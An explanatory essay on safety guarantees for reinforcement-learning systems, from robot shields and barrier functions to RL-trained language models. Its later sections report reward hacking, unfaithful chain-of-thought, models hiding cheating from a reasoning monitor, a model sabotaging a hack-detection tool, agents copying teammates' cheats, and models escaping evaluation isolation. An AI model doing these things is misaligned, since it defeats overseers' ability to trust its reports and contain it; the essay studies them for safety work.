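Neither the main aviation standard now in preparation nor EASA's proposed rules cover reinforcement learning yet. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing the standard together. Their presentation of the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes a first issue limited to supervised learning and to models that don't change after deployment, with reinforcement learning left to a second issue. The first issue also excludes the most critical components, those above level C on a scale where level A is for catastrophic failures.

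The first issue is behind schedule. SAE and EUROCAE had aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning is targeted for June 2027.

EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, these cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA intends to add reinforcement learning later. The third issue of EASA's concept paper on AI, which contains technical guidance, addresses reinforcement learning, but EASA (2026) still called that issue "Proposed" in a conference paper for September 2026.

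A manufacturer might try to fit the draft standard by using supervised learning to train a second network to copy a reinforcement-learned policy. The copy would still need a reference for correct behaviour, and the original policy can't serve as one unless someone has already shown that it is safe.

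## Would an explicit model supply the missing guarantees?

Proofs about whole runs need equations for the environment, which model-free training doesn't produce. One remedy is to add a model, either beside the policy or inside it. A rough model can be enough to reduce the amount of training data needed, but a proof about a model covers the real robot only if the model accounts for everything that could cause harm.

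### Limiting average harm

Designers can limit harm to some extent without a model. In constrained reinforcement learning, they give harmful events a cost, separate from the reward, and set a limit d on the expected cost per episode:

maximise J(π), subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the policy's expected return and C(π) is its expected cost, which measures harm. A common method trains the policy to maximise J(π) − λC(π), raising the weight λ when the measured cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. Both J and C are averages over episodes, so the agent can estimate them from experience.

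Suppose the cleaning robot's owner accepts that it gets stuck in at most 2% of runs. At the fork, turning left onto the wet route has an expected return of 0.95 and traps the robot 5% of the time, while turning right has an expected return of 0.9 and never traps it. The best policy within the limit still takes the wet route in 40% of runs, chosen at random. The robot then gets stuck in 0.4 × 5% = 2% of all runs, and its expected return is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.92.

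The limit also applies only to the average. A robot that works equally often in ten buildings, and gets stuck in 20% of runs in one but never in the other nine, also meets the limit. Setting d to zero would rule out the left turn, but an agent that learns from samples can't distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one.

### Shields

A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes before it reaches the motors and replaces unsafe ones, so nobody has to understand or verify the policy itself.

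If the system has finitely many states, engineers can compute a filter called a shield in advance. They list the states in which nothing bad has happened yet. Then they cross off every state from which no action is certain to lead to a state on the list, and repeat this until the list stops changing. The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the system on the list.

Suppose a robot moves zero, one or two tiles per time step towards a staircase and can change its speed by at most one tile per time step. If it is one tile from the stairs and moving at speed 2, it can only slow to 1, so it falls down the stairs on its next move. The procedure marks this state as unsafe. If the robot is three tiles away at speed 2, staying at that speed would take it to the unsafe state, so the shield makes it slow down while it can still stop in time.

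A shield of this kind needs to know which outcomes are possible, but not how probable they are. At the fork, it would block the left turn whether the chance of getting stuck was 5% or 0.1%. It also needs less than a full model of the environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists models that predict only costs, collisions or the risk of violations as a separate type, and names shielding as one of their uses. But the list of states still grows exponentially with the number of variables, so shields suit small systems.

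### A speed limit that depends on distance

Robots with continuous positions and speeds often use a control barrier function, h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region. The filter prevents h from falling too fast:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

As the robot approaches the edge, h shrinks, and so does the maximum rate at which h is allowed to decrease, which reaches zero at the edge.

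Suppose the robot must stay at least 2 metres from a wall. If x is its distance from the wall, the remaining margin is h = x − 2. With α = 0.5, its approach speed in metres per second can be at most 0.5h. At 6 metres from the wall, the margin is 4 metres and the speed limit is 2 metres per second. If the policy outputs an approach speed of 1.5 metres per second, the filter doesn't change it, but it would reduce a speed of 3 to 2. If the command also includes motion along the wall at 1 metre per second, the filter doesn't change that part.

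The guarantee depends on the sensor. If the sensor reads 1 metre too far, the filter allows too much speed at every distance:

| True distance | Limit with accurate sensor | Limit with sensor reading 1 m too far |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 2 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
| 4 m | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 2 m | Stop | 0.5 m/s |
| 1 m | Back away at 0.5 m/s | Stop |

The robot now stays 1 metre from the wall instead of 2. An engineer who knows the error never exceeds 1 metre can subtract 1 metre from every reading, which restores the guarantee. But if the sensor is accurate, the robot stays 3 metres away.

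The rule also assumes that the robot can change speed as fast as the filter requires. At 6 metres and 2 metres per second, following the falling speed limit requires braking at 1 metre per second squared. If the robot can brake at only 0.4, it needs 2²/(2 × 0.4) = 5 metres to stop and ends up 1 metre from the wall. With brakes half as strong, it would need 10 metres and would hit the wall. To prevent this, the barrier function has to include the robot's speed and braking strength as well as the distance. In each of these cases, the filter would calculate correctly from a wrong model of the robot.

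### Training with a filter

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, combined a barrier filter with PPO. During training, the filter corrected unsafe actions, and the reward penalised the policy for proposing them. They compared this with simpler methods in a simulated navigation task, where a point had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table gives the success rates in 1,000 random layouts:

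| Training | Success with filter in use | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the filter did worse once the filter was removed than a policy trained without any protection, apparently because it had come to rely on the corrections. Adding the penalty largely solved this problem, but the policy still failed about seven times as often without the filter as with it. Without the filter, it did only slightly better than the policy trained with the penalty alone, and the difference could be due to chance. That difference grew to about four percentage points when the researchers also varied the dynamics at random.

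They then trained policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid and ran them on the real robot without a filter, partly because noisy sensors make a filter unreliable there. The robot steered around obstacles even when its commands would have led to a collision. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, where a policy trained without the barrier stumbled. This is good evidence that the training helped, but no guarantee applies because, without a filter, nothing checks the robot's actions as it runs.

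Yang and colleagues call their method model-free because it doesn't need a model of the robot's full dynamics. It still needs a simplified model, such as one of how the joints move the foot, and someone has to write the barrier function.

### A model-free filter with a model-based certificate

A predictive safety filter predicts the system's states several steps ahead. It searches for the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps all of these states within limits and leaves the system in a state from which it can remain safe. The predictions normally come from known equations, such as x′ = Ax + Bu.

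*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the form of this calculation but uses PPO to learn the constraints from rewards and penalties. In a simulated cart-pole task where the commands contained large errors, the system broke its safety limits in 85% of steps without a filter. An ordinary neural-network filter reduced this to 9.6%, and a conventional predictive filter failed because it couldn't find a solution. The new filter had no violations in 100 episodes, which by the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 3% of episodes.

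Because the filter still solves a structured optimisation problem, Yin and colleagues could also derive a certificate for it. If a certain calculation gives a non-negative result, the filter keeps the system in a chosen safe set from every starting state in that set, whatever action the controller proposes. But the calculation uses A and B, so the proof needs the model that training avoided. It also assumes that the filter solves its optimisation problem exactly, whereas the researchers found about ten rounds of approximation good enough in practice. The certificate covers only linear systems, so the result for the simulated cart-pole, which is nonlinear, is a test result and not a guarantee.

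### A planner as the policy

A third approach is to put the model inside the policy. Banker and Mesbah propose replacing the policy network with model predictive control (MPC), a standard method in process engineering. At each step, the controller uses a model to plan a sequence of actions that minimises a cost function while satisfying constraints. It carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. Model-free reinforcement learning then adjusts the model, the cost function and the constraints according to the rewards the controller receives.

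Engineers can inspect the path predicted by a policy that contains a planner, or replace one component without retraining the rest. They can also hold fixed any component they are sure of, which leaves less to learn. But a planner is harder to differentiate through than a network, and it has to solve an optimisation problem before every action.

Banker and Mesbah point out that a planner often doesn't need an accurate model to act optimally, because learning can compensate for the model's errors. This helps performance but can undermine a guarantee. Take the robot that steers towards the centre line of its corridor, where a sideways move of u from distance x incurs a penalty of x² + u². Suppose its planner looks one step ahead using the model x′ = x + bu and chooses u = −x/b, the move it predicts will put the robot exactly on the line.

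With the correct value, b = 1, the total cost from a distance of 1 is 2. Model-free tuning would raise b to 1.618 and so reduce the cost to 1.618, the lowest possible. The policy would then be optimal, but its model would wrongly predict that the robot reaches the line in one step, when it would still be 0.38 away. If the planner used the same prediction to check a safety constraint, it could approve an unsafe action. One solution is to let learning change the cost function but hold fixed the part of the model that the constraints use.

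Banker and Mesbah acknowledge that guarantees for such policies have mostly been limited to linear systems or to controllers that ignore uncertainty in the model. Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri (2025), in *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based Reinforcement Learning*, account for this uncertainty by requiring a planner to satisfy a barrier condition with a stated probability. Reinforcement learning tunes both this condition and the planner's estimate of later costs. However, their test problem was also linear.

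### Optimal and fragile

Even with an exact model, the optimal controller may not be robust. Engineers knew by the 1970s that the linear quadratic regulator, if it can measure the whole state, remains stable with motors anywhere from just over half to twice as strong as the model assumes. In practice, a controller often has to estimate part of the state from noisy sensors. The standard design for this case, the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, uses the same model to compute the best estimate and the best action.

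Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what margins this design guarantees. The abstract reads, in full, "There are none." He proved this with a system that has two state variables and one noisy measurement. Let m be the real strength of the motor divided by the strength in the model. The system can be stable only if:

m < 1 + 1/(df)

The number f grows with the weight the designer puts on errors in the state, and d grows with the assumed strength of disturbances. Both are always above 4, so a motor 6.25% stronger than the model assumes always makes the system unstable. If both are 10, an error just over 1% is enough, and if both are 100, just over 0.01%, even though the controller is optimal for its model in every case.

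Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each design. He also suggested that adding fictitious disturbances when designing the estimator might remedy the problem. His example shows that optimality alone can't guarantee robustness, though it doesn't show that all optimal controllers are fragile. Doyle could still use the equations to calculate exactly how much error the controller could tolerate.

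### Learned models are networks too

An agent can learn a model from data when nobody can write down the equations, but for a robot with a camera, that model is usually another large neural network. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that "world model" can now mean anything from a model of a system's dynamics to a video generator or a network that predicts observations and actions together.

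An engineer can use a separate world model to predict what will happen if the robot turns left, but may not be able to tell why the model makes that prediction or whether it will be right in an unfamiliar building. In models such as TD-MPC2's, the numbers that describe the state aren't labelled as known quantities such as position or speed. Verifying a policy together with such a model means analysing two opaque networks instead of one.

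A model is most likely to have errors that a planner can exploit where it has little data. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that trains mainly in one corridor. Its model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, but forklifts sometimes use the shortcut and the robot has never met one there.

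Learning a model doesn't avoid the limits of testing, because the model's probabilities come from the same kind of evidence. Suppose a forklift blocks the shortcut in one of every 2,000 trips. There is a 61% chance that 1,000 training trips include no forklift, and a model estimated by counting outcomes would then give a blockage zero probability. A verifier could correctly prove that the robot never collides in this model, but the data would show only that the probability of a blockage is below about 3 in 1,000.

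Researchers can measure such errors when they know the true process. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) optimises a controller against a learned model and evaluates it under the real process, so if the controller exploited the model's errors, its result would fall short of the ideal. The warehouse robot's designers don't know the true process, so they can't make this comparison.

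### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to build AI safety around explicit models despite these problems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that an AI system have three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what its designers are unsure about. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can check.

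For the warehouse robot, the world model would describe how people and forklifts might move. The specification might be that the robot has less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of hitting a person. The verifier would have to show that the robot meets this limit in the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing is inadequate for very capable systems, partly because such a system might detect a test and behave differently. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later helped cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

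They also show how knowing a system's structure can support much stronger conclusions than testing the whole system. Suppose a robot has a camera and a laser scanner, and each fails to detect a person once in 1,000 encounters. If the failures are independent, both sensors miss the same person only once in a million encounters. Engineers could support this figure with about 3,000 trials of each sensor without a failure, instead of three million trials of the complete robot. But this reasoning depends on the failures being independent. If thick dust blinds both sensors in one of every 10,000 encounters, both will miss a person at least a hundred times as often as calculated.

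*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls provable safety the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says the aim is to make it physically impossible for even a superintelligent adversary to cause harm.

### Can anyone write the world model?

Critics doubt that an adequate world model is possible outside controlled settings. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather work out directly which threats matter. Dickson (2024) writes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal proofs work on fully specified systems of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set.

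*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) contrasted robots with seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. A proof about software can refer to a known, fixed model of the computer, but a robot's designers know its surroundings only partly. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a similar argument by Jilk, who considers it intractable to link an agent's actions to real-world outcomes without a complete physical model. Jilk finds a module that restricts actions to a permitted set, much like a safety filter, only "marginally more feasible".

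*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) raises a more abstract objection. It derives a limit on every sound verification system, however much computing power the system has. The limit concerns cases that contain more information than the system can handle. It gives little reason to expect a proof about a particular warehouse robot to fail, and the missing forklifts are a much more practical problem.

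The main reply to the critics is that a model needn't be complete. Dalrymple and colleagues say it should cover the effects relevant to the safety specification and, where possible, overestimate what could happen. The warehouse model needn't predict where each forklift will go. It can assume that one might come out of any doorway at up to its top speed. If the robot is safe under that assumption, it is safe whatever the drivers do, as long as no forklift exceeds that speed.

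This approach works well for hazards that someone has thought of and can bound. But the more hazards a model includes, the fewer actions remain safe. A robot that has to expect a forklift at every doorway will move slowly, and one that has to allow for a collapsing floor can't move at all. It is also unclear how to bound what people might do after talking to an AI system, which matters for the stronger claims that Tegmark and Omohundro make.

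Hatfield-Dodds is right that the proposal moves the problem, but moving it can still be useful. Engineers can test an assumption such as "no forklift exceeds 3 metres per second", enforce it with a speed limiter and monitor it in use. Testing needs assumptions too, such as that the test conditions match the conditions of use. Better theorem provers would help with the verifier, but they wouldn't resolve the critics' objection, because a proof can't reveal a hazard that the model leaves out.

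In 2026, guaranteed safe AI is still mainly a research programme. EA Crux Project, an online wiki, reports that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £59 million to related work over three to five years, but describes the world models as still in the research phase. Delgrange writes that current shields and certificates either need an accurate model of the safety-relevant parts of the environment, need its full dynamics, or don't scale to large problems. He argues that in open-ended settings, these assumptions fail where people most need guarantees.

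Delgrange proposes that agents learn world models that record how reliable the models are in each area. A verifier could then mark the warehouse shortcut as uncertified until the robot had collected enough data there. In unfamiliar surroundings, a language model would write a candidate world model as a short program. A verifier would check the program, and the agent would revise it after trying it out. He presents this as a vision for future research, and notes that current estimates of a learned model's error often assume that the agent has explored everywhere or that its data don't change.

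Engineers can also change the environment to fit the model. If the warehouse installs a gate that keeps forklifts out of the shortcut while the robot is inside, a simple model without forklifts becomes accurate. Factories have long used fences to keep people away from industrial robots for much the same reason. Engineers can't do this for a delivery robot on a public street, because they can't close the street to other traffic.

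## Do the same limits hold for language models trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In Markov decision process terms, the state is the text so far, including the user's question, and the action is the next token. The policy is the network, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. The reward usually comes at the end of the answer. For a maths problem, a program can check the final number, and for code, it can run tests. For an essay, the reward often comes from a second network that predicts which answers people prefer.

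Text generation has simpler transitions than any robot's environment. If the language model writes "cat", the next state is the old text followed by "cat". Training is still model-free because the usual algorithms don't use these known transitions to plan. They sample whole answers, score them and apply a policy gradient. When a language model only answers questions, the lack of a model of the environment therefore explains little of why it is hard to interpret or certify. The size of the network and the difficulty of defining a good answer matter more. The lack of a model of the environment becomes important when the language model works as an agent that runs commands, visits websites or writes to people, because nobody can write down how all of these will respond.

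### Eight answers to one problem

In 2024, researchers at DeepSeek and their colleagues introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces PPO's critic with a comparison between several answers to the same problem.

Suppose the model answers a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The advantage of each answer is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation:

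Correct answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73

Wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The update makes every token in the two correct answers more likely and every token in the six wrong ones less likely, with clipping as in PPO. If only one answer had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so rare successes get more weight. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Khatri and colleagues' ScaleRL recipe leaves such problems out of the update. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, and it performed similarly.

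All tokens in an answer share one advantage, so the update reinforces every step of a correct answer, including two mistakes that cancel out. It also discourages every step of a wrong answer, even if only the last line was wrong. Over many answers these errors partly average out, because sound steps lead to correct answers more often. But if the reward depends only on the final number, training never rewards the model for explaining truthfully how it reached that number.

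### What pretraining supplies

A language model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text before reinforcement learning begins. This pretraining largely solves the problem of finding the first reward. A policy that chose at random among 100,000 tokens would produce a particular five-token answer once in 10²⁵ attempts on average. A pretrained model that solves a problem 5% of the time gets at least one correct answer in about a third of groups of eight attempts.

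Reinforcement learning can then be a small part of the total training. According to Khatri and colleagues, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. They also note that OpenAI increased the compute for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between its models o1 and o3. Model-free learning still needs a lot of experience, but the policy now learns much of what it needs from text that people have written.

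It is less clear whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or mostly makes the model use its existing ones more often. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng and colleagues compared a model before and after training on maths, using 16 answers from each version to each of 240 questions. They grouped the answers by strategy, so an exhaustive search and an algebraic shortcut counted as different. After training, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three strategies, while the trained model used only one across all 16 answers.

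However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because if the original model used a strategy 5% of the time, there would be a 44% chance that none of its 16 answers used it.

Cheng and colleagues also analysed an idealised version of this training. Suppose a model uses strategies A, B and C for 50%, 30% and 20% of its answers, and only A and B work on the training problems. Training removes C and keeps the ratio between the other two, so A rises to 62.5% and B to 37.5%. If a new problem resembles the training problems but only C solves it, the model now fails where it used to succeed a fifth of the time. In their experiments, training on maths always improved performance in maths, but it improved some other subjects and harmed others. Two models trained on the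 same problems often changed in opposite directions.

### Does the written reasoning explain the answer?

Pretraining also gives the policy a language to reason in. Many models write a long chain of thought before their final answer, so a person can read what looks like the reason for it. Researchers had to train probes to find anything comparable in the Sokoban agent.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasons are the real ones by adding a hint, such as "I keep coming back to C", to a multiple-choice question. If the model chooses B without the hint and C with it, the hint probably caused the change, and a complete explanation would mention it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time when it had used them, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

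The details of the reasoning can also be misleading. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but an analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

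*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared pairs of reasoning texts in which the same model reached opposite conclusions on the same question. These pairs were 96% as similar as pairs whose conclusions agreed, and only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed with its answer. Similarity measures can miss one decisive word, so this doesn't prove that the reasoning was irrelevant. But a reader would often have had trouble predicting the conclusion from the steps alone.

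A model can mention a hint in its reasoning without disclosing that the hint influenced its answer. For example, it might write "the user suggests C" and then argue for C on other grounds. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates reasoning that only acknowledges a hint from reasoning with at least one step that relies on it.

Reinforcement learning can make these omissions worse. In an arithmetic experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), 75% of the hints during training were correct, so a model could earn about 75% of the reward by copying them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong hints increasingly often but rarely mentioned them. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained on tasks with a loophole in the scoring. The models used the loophole in more than 99% of cases, yet in five of six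 environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

The text can also become harder to read. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, mixed languages in its reasoning. For its successor, R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

A different reward can also make the reasoning more complete. All four training changes tested in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* made the model mention hints much more often. *CRoS* (2026) reports examples in which its method made a model name the hint, while other training methods produced a plausible justification that omitted it. In those examples the model still changed a correct answer to the wrong one in the hint, so the more honest reasoning did not make its answers more robust.

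The best defence of written reasoning is that most hint experiments use questions a model can answer without it, whereas in a long calculation the model needs the text to keep track of intermediate results. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. It also cites a 2026 study in which models kept writing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

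Written reasoning is therefore much more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out. An engineer learns something important if a model writes that it will fake a test result, but much less if it doesn't write this.

### Rewarding the wrong thing

The loopholes in Chen and colleagues' experiments are cases of reward hacking, as is the behaviour of the Tartu cars that drove around the line at a red light. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) defines reward hacking as earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. For example, if a faulty test expects an addition program to return 5 for 2 + 2, correct code fails, but a program with a special rule for those two numbers passes. Goal misgeneralisation is different because the policy can learn another goal even when the reward is right.

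Engineers can look for reward hacking in a model's reasoning, but penalising the model for what they find can make the hacking harder to detect. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor that read a model's reasoning could detect cheating on coding tasks. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained hard against it, the model kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid its intention.

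Reward hacking can also affect behaviour outside the tasks where a model learned it. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. When asked to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. If the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The cheating was the same in both cases, so its wider effects seem to depend on what the model had learned to associate with it, and a walking robot's policy has no such associations.

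Cheating can also spread without any training. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, giving them programming problems that included a faulty test. The instructions forbade code written only to pass that test. The agents could submit correct code that failed or report the test. Some worked alone, while others could read a record of their teammates' submissions. These results come from several of the experiments:

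| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

Agents may have treated acceptance as permission to cheat. This fits the large effect of the label. It also fits the results for agents working alone, where 30 of 68 cheated when told in a single sentence that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Agents may also have learned from the record how to pass a test that no correct program could pass, which fits the finding that many copied even a rejected cheat. Both effects probably contributed.

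The models' weights stayed fixed, and only the text the agents read changed. For a language model, that text is the state, so an evaluation of agents working alone covers only some of the states they will encounter in a team. It also can't support a statistical limit on failures in a team, because one agent's failure makes the next more likely. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

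These results vary a lot by model and setting. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't, but the difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. Warnings from honest teammates also reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

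The experiments also don't show that reinforcement learning caused the behavior. Vaid tested finished models and didn't compare them with versions that had only been pretrained. People often follow what others in their group do, and a model could learn the same habit from human text.

### Properties nobody can write down

A verifier needs an exact description of the inputs and the forbidden outputs, such as any motor power above 1.5. For a language model, the important property might be "never deceive the user". Whether the sentence "the bridge is safe" is deceptive depends on the bridge, on what information the model has about it and on how the reader will understand the sentence. No formula over the tokens captures this, so a verifier cannot check it.

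A language model's inputs make verification just as difficult. If a robot's distance reading changes by a centimetre, its action should usually stay the same, so engineers can require robustness to small changes. In text, changing one word can turn "keep the backup" into "delete the backup", and the model's response should change too. Verifying an agent that takes many actions would also require equations for how people, websites and other software behave.

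Model size is a further obstacle to verification. The transformers in the verification competition had at most 76,000 parameters, while the smaller model that Khatri and colleagues trained for 100,000 GPU-hours had about 100,000 times as many. Even if a verifier could handle any network, someone would still have to state the property to be verified.

Narrower guarantees are possible. If a language model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a small program can check every step, and if the proof passes, the theorem holds even if no one can interpret the model. Engineers can also prove properties of the software around a model, for example that a certain program can't write to a certain file. Each of these guarantees covers only one output or one restriction and doesn't establish what else the model will do.

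### An argument instead of a proof

Developers have begun to offer safety cases for the whole system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report in which a developer explains, point by point and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. A safety case can draw on proofs where they exist, but also on test results, monitoring and expert judgement, and a reviewer can reject it.

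OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is difficult to foresee.

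OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the safeguards that such an argument could rest on: the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), isolation from other systems, filters that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. A summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.

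That order of priority is sensible, because it is easier to argue that a model can't reach the internet than that it wouldn't misuse it. But isolation can also fail, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Once staff use a model for real work, it needs access to the internet and the company's code, so the safety argument has to rely more on alignment.

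Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects reviewers under commercial pressure to fall back on unprincipled judgements, so companies would continue as before, but with the reviewers' approval. He would rather slow AI development now, while researchers work out how to assess the risks. His objection is strongest against using safety cases as the only check on development. A weak safety case can still be useful if it includes its assumptions, because outsiders can then test them. Vaid's experiments, for example, test the assumption that agents behave the same way alone and in teams.

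### Readable plans and a wide range of action

Language models are arguably the most inspectable policies that model-free learning has produced. Researchers studying CoinRun had to rebuild the game to find out whether their agent had learned to reach the coin or the right-hand wall. A language-model agent may write down what it is trying to do, and its commands and messages are in languages that people can read. OpenAI now tests how easy its models are to monitor, and prefers a model that writes out its intention to cheat over one that cheats without writing it out. This advantage depends on how developers train the model, since a reward that punishes incriminating reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions.

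The opposing argument is that these policies can do far more than a cleaning robot. An engineer can list most of the ways the robot could cause harm and guard against them, for example by putting a gate across the stairs, but an agent that can write and run programs could cause harm in ways nobody has listed. More capable models may also be more persistent when they meet a restriction. OpenAI reports that earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their isolated environment, while a newer one built for long tasks often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways around them.

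Both arguments are sound, and because of the second, it matters how quickly people can act on what they read. According to 日本時事新聞, on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.
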